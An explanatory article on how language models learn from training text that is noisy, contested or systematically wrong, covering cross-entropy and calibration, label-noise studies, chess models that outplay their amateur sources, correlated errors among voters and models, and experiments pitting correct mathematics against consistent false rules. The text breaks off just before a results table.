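# Can AI models learn to reason well in fields whose written record is mostly unsettled or mistaken?

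## What a model learns when its sources disagree or are wrong

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. It gets most of its abilities from training on what people have written, such as books, encyclopedias, scientific papers, news and forum arguments. This written record is mostly right on many subjects but a poor guide to others. Health websites offer contradictory advice, some sciences have published findings that later failed to hold up, and philosophers have disputed certain questions for more than two thousand years. A model trained on all this might still learn to reason well about such subjects, or it might learn to reproduce the confusion. Which happens depends partly on the arithmetic of training, which is simple enough to do by hand.

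### Predicting the next piece of text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. Developers cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed the network the beginning of a passage. The network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The document already contains the real next token, so nobody has to grade the predictions.

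A formula called cross-entropy loss then scores the prediction as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this training as density estimation, in which the model's distribution over text comes to approximate the distribution that the training text came from. The network is far smaller than the corpus, so it has to compress the text and cannot keep everything. According to Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, this compression accounts for both a model's rough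 recall of its training text and its ability to go beyond it.

The formula has no term for truth. Suppose that 60% of the documents on some question give answer A and 40% give answer B, and that nothing else in them helps predict which answer they give. A model that predicts 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92, or about 0.67 nats. A model that predicts 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B has a loss of almost zero on each A document and 4.61 on each B document, for an average of about 1.85. These averages are the same whichever answer is true. Even if B is true and a model can infer that, predicting B at 0.99 gives it the highest average loss of the three, about 2.77.

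Training generally pushes a model to match its sources. Kalai and colleagues give a short derivation. If scaling all the model's probabilities above some threshold up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. Once it has, the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold equals their share of the corpus. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the reasoning from single tokens to whole answers. A model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. In more than 650 tests, they drew fifty answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and compared the size of the largest group with how often it was correct. Confidence closely matched accuracy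 in nearly all the pretrained models that answered straight away, even those with under a billion parameters.

All four question sets, two of mathematics and two of factual questions, had known answers, so the results don't show whether a model can judge how likely it is to be right on disputed questions. Minimizing the loss fits a model's probabilities to the text, so they match the truth only to the extent that the text does. On a disputed question, a probability of 0.6 may accurately estimate how often writers give answer A without being a useful estimate of whether A is correct.

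*HealthContradict* (2025) collects 1,840 web documents that conflict on 81 health questions. One question is whether coffee can help people lose weight. Without being given a document, the medical model Meditron3-8B assigned a probability of 0.59 to "no", although the benchmark's answer is "yes". This figure seems to reflect disagreement in the model's training documents, but it doesn't establish that they split in that proportion. When the researchers supplied a correct and an incorrect document together, the model gave the correct answer, so it had learned more than how often each answer appeared in training.

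The toy case also leaves out context. Suppose that half of the documents are formal and 90% of those give A, while only 30% of the informal ones do. The overall split is still 60/40. A model that ignores style has a loss of 0.67 nats, but a model that predicts 0.9 in formal documents and 0.3 in informal ones has a loss of about 0.47. So a model can lower its loss by learning who tends to give which answer. Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that an imitator will therefore answer questions about water like a hydrologist, and questions about astrology like an astrologer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that when training texts conflict, models lean towards formal texts with few spelling errors, and larger models do so more. The researchers could erase the preference, or create a new one, by changing which features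 went along with the majority view. So the models favoured good spelling because it went along with agreement with most of the other text, rather than because it had any special standing as a sign of truth.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. At temperature 1, a model that has learned the 60/40 split gives A six times in ten. At temperature 0.1 it gives A about 98 times in a hundred, and close to zero it gives only A. Lowering the temperature doesn't change what the model has learned, but it turns a modest majority among writers into near-unanimity in the model's answers, which is an improvement if the majority was right.

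After pretraining, developers shape a model's behaviour with examples, ratings or rewards, which is called post-training. Post-training can correct some of the errors a model learned from the record, and Kalai and colleagues credit it with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But it can also worsen calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that training on preferences between answers left it markedly miscalibrated, while training on example answers did much less harm. Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing earns a higher score on average than admitting ignorance.

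### Three ways for a record to be bad

How much of this matters depends on how the record came to be wrong.

Medieval scribes copying the same book seldom made the same mistake in the same place, so an editor can usually restore the original wording by comparing several copies. A model can do something similar when its sources' errors are independent, meaning that they differ from source to source and no single wrong answer gathers support. If 40% of documents give the right answer and the other 60% are split evenly among four wrong ones, each wrong answer appears in only 15%. A model learns those proportions during pretraining, and at low temperature it gives the right answer practically every time, even though most of its sources were wrong. Cunningham lists this averaging-out of noise first among five ways an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. Reasoning well about such a record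 means recovering the right answer more reliably than the typical source does, which can be measured with an answer key.

Shared errors are mistakes that many sources make in the same way. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and biologists repeated the number for three decades. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, in Lund, Sweden, reported 46 in 1956. Some of their colleagues had already counted 46 but abandoned their study because they could not find the other two. Cross-entropy training on the biology of 1950 would lead a model to give 48 a probability close to 1. Lowering the temperature would not correct the error, and adding more text from the same decades would reinforce it. A shared error also affects what people bother to write down, as the abandoned study shows, so the evidence against it may hardly appear in the record. A milder form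 arises when the people who write most about a subject are the least accurate, as Cunningham suspects is the case for conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience.

Reasoning well is harder when the accepted answer is wrong. A model would have to pick out observations in the record that the accepted answer cannot explain and give them more weight than the people who recorded them did. If it can't do that, it might at least assign the accepted answer less confidence than its sources express.

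Physicists have argued since the 1920s about what quantum mechanics implies about the world. The rival interpretations mostly predict the same measurements, so experiment has not decided between them. A whole field is unsettled when its experts disagree on the main questions and have no agreed way to decide them. Philosophy is probably the hardest case, because philosophers also disagree about what would count as an answer.

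Conceptual questions are those with no accessible answer key and no agreed method, but with better and worse arguments. A model can't be scored on them by counting correct answers, but it can be judged on whether it is uncertain where it should be and how well it assesses arguments. It should not be sure where the arguments don't warrant it. It also shouldn't set its confidence by copying the division of opinion in its sources, because that division depends on which camp publishes more, which view was fashionable when most of the text was written, and how many writers repeated their teachers. A reader can see that a proof of God's existence assumes its conclusion without knowing whether God exists. A model can likewise be better or worse at finding the faulty step, telling a serious objection from a merely verbal one, and applying the same test to arguments on both sides. Testing a model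 on these questions is awkward because the people best qualified to grade its answers disagree with each other.

Most subjects contain a mixture of errors and disagreements. A medical literature has misprints in its tables, a few false doctrines that nearly everyone accepts, and some open disputes about what counts as a disease. A model's success with the misprints is therefore weak evidence that it can handle the false doctrines or the disputes.

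### The imitator and the predictor

People often expect a model trained to imitate its sources to be no better than they are. If the field is confused, the model would write fluently but repeat the confusion. The 60/40 arithmetic gives this view some support. So does the baseline in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026). In its experiments on contradictory mathematics, a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of exactly 0.5.

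In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued against any such ceiling, on the grounds that predicting a particular text can be much harder than writing one like it (GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models). Anyone can multiply two large primes and post the product followed by its factors, but a model would have to factorise the product to predict what follows it. Similarly, a scientist only has to write down what happened in the laboratory, while a model has to predict those results. The same argument applies to human mistakes, since a model that can predict exactly which errors a person will make need not be prone to them itself.

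AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a more everyday example, credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease write down their patients' histories. A model that keeps getting better at predicting the next symptom in those notes eventually needs something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors don't have.

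Yudkowsky's argument is weak because a real network may not learn everything that would lower its loss. In the discussion below the post, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that models have limited resources and will use them where they improve prediction most. Kulveit said that random errors are nearly unpredictable, but that a model can often predict systematic errors most simply by repeating the faulty reasoning that produced them. If that is right, learning to predict errors that many people share often means learning to reason as they do. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, accepted that a perfect predictor would be far beyond human ability but thought that little followed from this about models nowhere near perfection. Christiano compared the problem to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires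 breaking the code, but a player can win a third of the time without any skill at codebreaking.

The imitation argument also has a gap, because it infers what a model has learned from the task it was trained on. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this to supposing that people doing arithmetic must be thinking about reproduction, since evolution selected their brains for it. Training to predict text can produce a lookup of common phrases or a working model of the subject, and we can't tell which from the loss function alone. The case of scattered errors above already shows that a model can exceed the supposed ceiling without deep understanding. Post-training also rewards things other than prediction, and one reviewer commenting on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought that by 2024 it had made the question of a purely predictive model academic.

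Even a model that had worked out the truth might not state it. Cunningham imagines a model that has found a pattern in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be in June, it would answer as an astronomer would, from the accepted theory. If given the opening of an observation report, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it would continue with the true position. Both are correct predictions of text, so the model's better knowledge would appear only where the text depends on the planet's actual position rather than on beliefs about it.

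Yudkowsky's strongest examples, factors, laboratory results and fevers, are facts that got into the text whether or not the writer understood them, and training penalizes a model for predicting them badly. The literature of unsettled fields contains far fewer such facts. The literature on free will, for example, would read the same whether or not people have free will. But it does show people catching one another's mistakes. A reply exposes a hidden assumption, and occasionally an author concedes the point. To predict that reply, a model needs some grasp of where the argument fails, so pretraining might teach it to judge arguments on a question even though nothing in the record could teach it the answer.

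## Mislabelled images and amateur chess games

Image recognition offers the simplest test of learning from bad sources, because experimenters know the right answer for every picture and can add whatever errors they like. A network learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. Researchers call wrong labels "label noise". Networks can tolerate a surprising amount of it, provided that the errors don't all favour the same wrong answer.

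### Digits with 89% of the labels wrong

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image-recognition networks on correctly labelled pictures mixed with randomly labelled ones. Their easiest dataset was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a small network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, a much larger network scored over 85% with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time with five random labels per correct one. Simpler networks were less accurate, and a perceptron, which has no intermediate layers, classified only about 40% of digits correctly at the highest proportion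 of random labels.

If one of 101 copies of a handwritten 7 is labelled correctly and the other 100 are labelled at random from the ten digits, about ten of the random labels will also be right. The label "7" then appears about 11 times, and each of the nine wrong labels about 10 times. About 89% of the labels are wrong, but the right label is still the most common. A network that matched these proportions exactly would give the right digit a probability of 0.109 and each of the others 0.099. If it sampled its answers from those probabilities, as a language model does at temperature 1, it would be right 11% of the time. But researchers grade an image classifier only on its most probable answer, which is equivalent to sampling at temperature zero, so a lead of one percentage point is enough for its answer to be correct.

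That lead is far too small to see in the labels of any one picture. In most of the experiments, each picture of a digit appeared about a hundred times, with varying labels. The count for each label varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the most common of the nine wrong labels would typically appear 14 or 15 times, more than the right label's 11. The network must therefore have pooled labels across thousands of pictures that look alike. In a control experiment that supports this, Rolnick and colleagues took the randomly labelled examples from fresh pictures instead of repeats, and the results were practically identical.

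The pooling happens because training adjusts the network once per batch of examples. Within a batch, random labels push the network in different directions and their effects roughly cancel out, while the effects of correct labels add up. Larger batches made the network more robust, which fits this explanation. When the researchers simulated infinitely large batches with a modified loss formula, accuracy didn't fall at all as the noise increased.

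Noise does increase the number of correct labels a network needs. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each was accompanied by ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each was accompanied by fifty. Including the random labels, the training set grew from about 22,000 examples to about 510,000. Earlier studies had usually replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so more noise also meant fewer correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects and found that losing correct labels did more harm than adding wrong ones. If the same is true of text, the number of sound documents on a question matters as well as their share of the total.

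A large network can also reduce its loss by memorising individual examples, including those with wrong labels, and earlier work had shown that networks can fit entirely random labels this way. But memorising would not help the network with digits it had never seen, so the 91% is good evidence that it had learned what the digits look like.

### How much noise is too much

The limit is easy to derive. Suppose that there are K classes, that a fraction p of the labels is wrong, and that the errors spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes. The right label then has a share of 1 − p and each wrong one has p/(K − 1). The right label leads when

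1 − p > p/(K − 1).

Multiplying both sides by K − 1 and collecting the terms in p gives

p < (K − 1)/K.

The limit is 50% noise with two classes, 90% with ten, and 99.9% with a thousand. The most diluted MNIST experiment had 89.1% noise (90/101), just below the limit for ten classes.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below this limit, a network whose estimates converge on the true label frequencies will eventually do as well as any classifier could with clean labels. Evenly spread noise shrinks the differences between the class probabilities without changing their order, so the most probable class stays the most probable, even for a picture that was already ambiguous. The guarantee in *rSDNet* (2026), for a different family of loss functions, still assumes the same limit. The proof by Priebe and colleagues assumes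 unlimited data, though, and the MNIST results show how quickly the need for data grows.

The limit also depends on the errors being spread out. If every mislabelled 7 carries the label "1", then "1" becomes the most common label for 7s once more than half of their labels are wrong, however many other digits exist. With s equally common wrong labels, the same algebra gives a limit of s/(s + 1). Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, using four training methods designed for noisy labels. When all the errors in a class went to one wrong label, the methods scored between 57% and 83% at 40% noise, but only 12% to 23% at 60% noise. When the errors went to five wrong labels, the scores at 60% noise were between 50% and 82%. At 80% noise with a single wrong label, three of the four methods had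 learned the wrong label and scored below 7%, which is worse than guessing.

Real labellers are more likely to confuse a truck with a car than with a frog, so Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise biased towards particular classes. They used 20 noisy labels per correct one and increased the share of one wrong label until it was as common as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. Bias towards easily confused digits did slightly less damage than bias towards arbitrary ones. They did not test a wrong label that was more common than the right one.

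A low overall error rate can also mislead a model if the errors are concentrated on one kind of image. Suppose that only 10% of the labels are wrong, but that all the errors fall on sevens with a crossbar, so most of those sevens are labelled "1". In simulations with artificial data, Oyen and colleagues concentrated the errors on the most clear-cut members of each class, and accuracy dropped significantly at noise levels of 10% and 20%.

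Errors do the most damage when an adversary chooses them. According to *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a learner that must guarantee an error rate of ε on any data can tolerate a share of malicious examples below ε/(1 + ε). For a 5% error rate, that limit is about 4.8% of the examples, compared with nearly 50% for random errors with two classes.

### Mistakes that people make

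Human errors are partly random and partly shared. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid three online workers to label each training picture in CIFAR-10. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time, and a vote among the three was wrong 9% of the time. If the workers had erred independently, the vote would have been wrong for at most about 8.3% of the pictures, because it can only go wrong when at least two workers do. Some pictures evidently misled several people at once. In a harder version with 100 classes and one worker per picture, a wrong label was more common than the right one for pine trees, shrews and streetcars. A network that followed the most common label would learn the error for those classes.

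Networks pick up such errors differently from random ones. In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) trained 1,500 networks on the workers' labels, leaving out a different random part of a test group each time. They compared how often networks gave a picture its wrong label with and without that picture in the training data. An error that a network has merely memorised should disappear when the picture is removed. But for many human errors, networks that had never seen the picture still gave the workers' wrong answer more than 60% of the time, because they had learned it from similar pictures with the same mistake. For example, workers had often labelled one cluster of deer as horses.

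This was much rarer with artificial errors, even when they confused each pair of classes at the same rate as the human errors did. The human errors also reduced accuracy by up to 6% more. Standard remedies struggle because they mostly rely on networks learning simple patterns before memorising exceptions, which doesn't help when the mistake is itself a simple pattern.

### A chess model stronger than its teachers

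A chess experiment resembles language models more closely than the image experiments do, because language models produce text and learn from writers of varying ability. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on written records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. The models learned to predict the next character in lists of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings, which measure playing strength.

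The researchers trained each model only on games between players below a rating of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three of its settings, and calculated a rating from the results. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. On this kind of rating scale, a player rated 1500 should score over 90% against one rated 1000, so the model capped at 1000 was much stronger than anyone it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, which they define as a model earning a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its data.

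The effect depended on temperature. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator picks each move as often as the players did, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. (The proof assumes that all the players contribute equally to every position.) At low temperature, the model nearly always plays the most common move. Amateurs often play sensibly until they make a serious mistake, and if they make different mistakes, the good move is the most common. In 100 games by the 1000-capped model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. By Stockfish's estimate, the chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but it rose much more in a few positions.

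Most positions after about the fifteenth move appear only once in the data, so the players can't literally have voted on them. As with the handwritten digits, the model must have pooled evidence from similar cases. Zhang and colleagues found some sign of this in the model's internal representations, which grouped positions partly by who was winning.

The model with a cap of 1500 did not play above that rating. The explanation in *Transcendence* is that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but the gap between 1500 and 2000 involves more than random slips. Better players' remaining mistakes come from things that none of them understand, so these mistakes don't average out. In support, the paper reports that players' moves in the same position varied less as the cap rose. This is suggestive, but it rests on only three datasets and on positions that occurred more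 than 100 times, which are mostly openings and endgames.

An older project supports the same conclusion. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of networks that imitate players at particular levels. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the version trained on players rated around 1100 had a Lichess rating of 1487 in fast games, although that figure comes from play on the website, not a controlled test. Maia networks trained on very different levels chose the same move between 65% and 79% of the time, so the typical choice changes with skill in up to about a third of positions. Some of those changes will be between equally good moves, but where the stronger players' choice is better, adding more games by weak players would only reinforce the worse move.

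### Why a vote can beat the voters

The argument behind this dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a proof that if voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, the majority approaches certainty as the group grows. Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven judges the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. If each judge is right less than half the time, majority voting lowers accuracy instead. Three judges who are each right 40% of the time give a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

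If the three judges always err together, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge. Most real groups fall somewhere between always erring together and erring independently. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), which pools algorithms that infer causes from data, notes that algorithms with the same inputs and similar designs are unlikely to err independently. It suggests mixing different kinds of algorithm and adding an outside expert.

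The benefit of combining judges shrinks quickly as their errors become more correlated. If the errors of n judges have a correlation of r with each other, the group is worth about n/(1 + r(n − 1)) independent judges, and never more than 1/r, however large it gets. This follows from an example in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a paper on combining models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Thirty answers from different models were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones. Similar training text and features of the questions themselves are possible causes of the correlation. Mistakes in the answer key played only a small part.

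People's errors seem to be less correlated than those of language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, a crowd, however large, is equivalent to at most ten independent forecasters if the correlation is 0.1, and at most 1.3 if it is 0.77.

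Multiple-choice questions show the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. The voters here were trained models rather than sources in a training set, but the same arithmetic works against a model whose sources learned their errors from one another.

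### Other routes past the sources

An imitator can surpass its sources in ways other than voting. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways to do so: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. To test them separately, they built an invented world of about 25,000 fictional people, places and other things, linked by 54,500 facts. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts, held false beliefs about others, and wrote paragraphs based on its beliefs. They then trained small language models on those paragraphs. Because the world was fictional, the models couldn't have learned the answers anywhere else.

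Denoising means averaging out independent errors, as in the chess experiment. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had the rest wrong in its own way. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 it did about as well as a single expert. The number of experts mattered because each one repeated its own mistakes, so a million paragraphs by the same few authors contain far fewer independent errors than a million by different authors.

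In skill selection, the model learns to follow whichever sources are good on the subject at hand. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones right, and a doctor does the reverse. On an evenly mixed test, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about both subjects, an imitator at temperature 1 also scores 60%. But if each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the imitator scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%, still at temperature 1. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues proved that the imitator can beat both in this way only if, on average, the expert who is better on a question also writes more about it.

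Their experiment divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew, the model was almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the way to overcome misconceptions that non-experts share. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because they seem to have generated each expert's false beliefs separately. It also assumes that people write most about what they know best, and Cunningham suspects the opposite is true of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

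A training method can also select the better labels explicitly. *REALM* (2026) trained a language model on labels from one reliable annotator and two who answered almost at random. With ordinary training, the model learned much of the noise. A method that estimated each annotator's reliability during training gave the two poor ones less weight and did better, including when their errors were systematic. This works when reliability can be inferred from the labels. In a field whose experts disagree about who is reliable, the estimate would be much harder to trust.

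Skill generalization means combining what different sources know to answer questions that no single source could. For example, one test question asked which award the screenwriter of a fictional work had received, when one expert knew who the screenwriter was and another knew about the award. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts. After training on 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer, it correctly answered 34% of the questions that needed facts from two experts, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples. Rewording the paragraphs of individual facts in several ways raised it to 37%, but rewording the two-step examples made no difference.

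Accuracy passed 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate answer, here the screenwriter's name, before the final one. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, since some expert knew the answer to each step. So the model often had both facts it needed but failed to combine them unless it wrote out the intermediate step.

Even the questions that drew on more than one expert could be answered from facts some expert already knew. The taxonomy leaves out what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, and Zhang and colleagues are similarly careful about chess. They say their results are evidence that a model can remove errors, and give no reason to think it could find solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

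## Mathematics texts that give both right and wrong answers

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem can follow a rule. Someone who believes that 3(2x + 5) equals 6x + 5 will get every problem of that kind wrong in the same way, and a model could learn this false rule as easily as the correct one. Experimenters can therefore use mathematics to test whether training favours a true rule over a false one when the text contains both equally often.

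Konstantin Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics that was half wrong. *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* reported that small models preferred correct solutions over randomly wrong ones in 83% of comparisons, but that the preference vanished when the errors followed one consistent rule. The revised version, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, keeps that contrast but withdraws several claims, because the original test had made the models look more truthful than they were.

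### Two solutions to every problem

Krestnikov wrote a program that generated problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one.

One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15. In the corpus with random errors, the program inserted a plausible mistake at a random step, for example ending with 2x + 11. In the corpus with a consistent false rule, every solution to this type of problem multiplied only the first term in the bracket, so the expansion here was 6x + 5 and the answer was 2x + 5.

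The main models were transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading commercial models. They processed the text one character at a time. Krestnikov trained most versions four times from different random starting points to see whether the results were stable.

The first version of the study gave a trained model a problem with one correct and one incorrect solution and checked which solution the model assigned the higher probability. This test is fair when there is only one false rule but misleading when the errors vary. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are right and the wrong ones take four equally common forms. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125. Because the right answer is more probable than any single wrong one, the model scores 100% and appears to prefer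 the truth, although it has learned only how common each answer is.

For the revised version, Krestnikov listed every false solution that the error program could have produced for a problem. The new measure, called the aggregate share, compares the right answer with all of them together:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers).

In the example, this gives 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5. A share above 50% means the model gives the right answer more probability than its frequency in the text justifies.

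This measure can err in the other direction. A model that can't do the mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong answers, so its share falls below 50% even if nothing biases it towards false answers. To test this effect, Krestnikov also trained models on text without errors, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. Low shares in the smallest models are therefore weak evidence of anything other than poor mathematical ability.

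### Random errors and a consistent false rule

When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter models gave the right answer a share of 59.0%, compared with the 50% that copying would give. The figure was 77.6% in a pairwise comparison, but about two-thirds of that apparent advantage came from leaving out the other possible errors. The share was below 50% in all the smaller models. In a second corpus, where each problem appeared only once, with either a right or a wrong solution, the share was 59.4% at 86 million parameters and already 57.6% at 12 million.

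The advantage disappeared against a consistent false rule. In the second corpus the share was 50.1% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov then trained larger models of a more modern design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Their shares stayed between 49.3% and 50.7% against one false rule, and between 54.5% and 56.8% against random errors. Neither share showed a clear trend with size, so nothing in this range suggests that a larger model would do better against the false rule.

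A false rule could mislead the models if it was regular, even when it contradicted the other false rules. In one corpus, sums were one too high and differences two too low, so adding a number and then subtracting it no longer led back to the starting point. The smallest models still chose the correct solution in only 49.0% of pairs. The contradiction didn't help them choose correctly, although philosophers sometimes suggest that truths fit together in a way that falsehoods do not.

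Krestnikov found the same thing in ordinary prose by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When each name always had the same substitute, models of all four main sizes preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, which is no better than chance. Scores were higher when names were replaced at random, but Krestnikov draws no conclusion from them because, with so many possible substitutes, a model that merely copied frequencies would have preferred the original in nearly every pair.

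Krestnikov also had the models write their own solutions, always taking the most probable next character. At 86 million parameters, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. Neither kind solved any multi-step arithmetic problems, so their averages on the other three types were about 70% and 47%. The 47% is roughly what one would expect from a model that follows the right rule half the time. The 70% doesn't show a strong preference for truth, because random errors split the remaining probability among many wrong answers, as they did with the mislabelled digits.

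When most of the solutions were false, the models usually preferred the false answer. When 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, the smallest models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because there is only one false answer. A model that always chose the majority answer would have chosen the false one every time, so these models followed the majority somewhat less closely than they could have.

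Random errors did less harm, even in large numbers. When each correct solution appeared alongside four wrong ones with different random errors, the right answer still had a 36.1% share in the 86-million-parameter models, compared with the 20% it would have had if the models had copied the proportions in their training texts.

### Is truth cheaper to store?

Krestnikov's explanation relies on a link between prediction and compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in fewer bits, because a token the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A model with lower cross-entropy loss on the text therefore produces a smaller file. According to the minimum description length principle, which Rissanen proposed in 1978, the best theory of some data is the one that minimizes the total length of the theory and the data encoded with it.

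The rules of correct algebra take the same number of bits to record however many problems they solve, but random errors have to be recorded one by one. If there are 16 equally likely errors for each problem, recording which one occurred takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, or 20,000 bits for 5,000 problems. A consistent false rule, such as forgetting the second term in a bracket, takes about as few bits as the correct rule. On this view, truth has an advantage over random errors because it takes fewer bits to encode, but it has no advantage over a consistent false rule.

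The first version of the study went further and proposed that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false alternative is more complicated. Its evidence was an experiment that mixed several false rules at random. The correct solution won 46.6% of pairs with one false rule, 77.6% with two and 88.3% with ten, but the aggregate share fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten. The win rate jumps between one rule and two because a copying model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, which ties with a single false answer at 0.5 but beats two false answers at 0.25 each.

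A second experiment used false rules that required the model to remember 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. At 86 million parameters, the right answer's shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so requiring the model to remember more numbers did not strengthen its preference for the right answer. The simplest rule is the one exception to the main finding, because it was a single consistent rule and the right answer's share was still above 50% at every model size tested. Krestnikov leaves open which features of a false rule allow a model to favor the right answer anyway.

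Krestnikov therefore withdrew the sliding scale, along with two other claims. One was that the preference for truth over random errors appeared at every model size. The other was that models did worse than chance against a consistent false rule. The false solutions had been slightly shorter, which made them more probable, and most of the gap disappeared in problems where both solutions were the same length.

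The rest of the compression hypothesis is an interpretation that the experiments do not test directly, and it has a gap. Because matching the text's frequencies gives the lowest loss, a perfect compressor of a corpus in which half the answers are wrong would give the right answer a probability of exactly 0.5, whether the errors followed a pattern or were scattered. The extra nine points must therefore come from real networks compressing imperfectly. They may, for example, learn predictable patterns more firmly than unpredictable ones, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

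### Errors that the model can predict

A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than complexity. Krestnikov scored the models against the same family of false answers in every version but varied how the corpus chose among them. In some versions, the false answer was the correct product plus a number from a fixed list of ten, chosen by the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. If the entry for 3 were 7, the false answer to 24 × 13 would be 319 instead of 312. Other versions used the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn. One used a formula involving all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned. The table gives the results at 474 million parameters.

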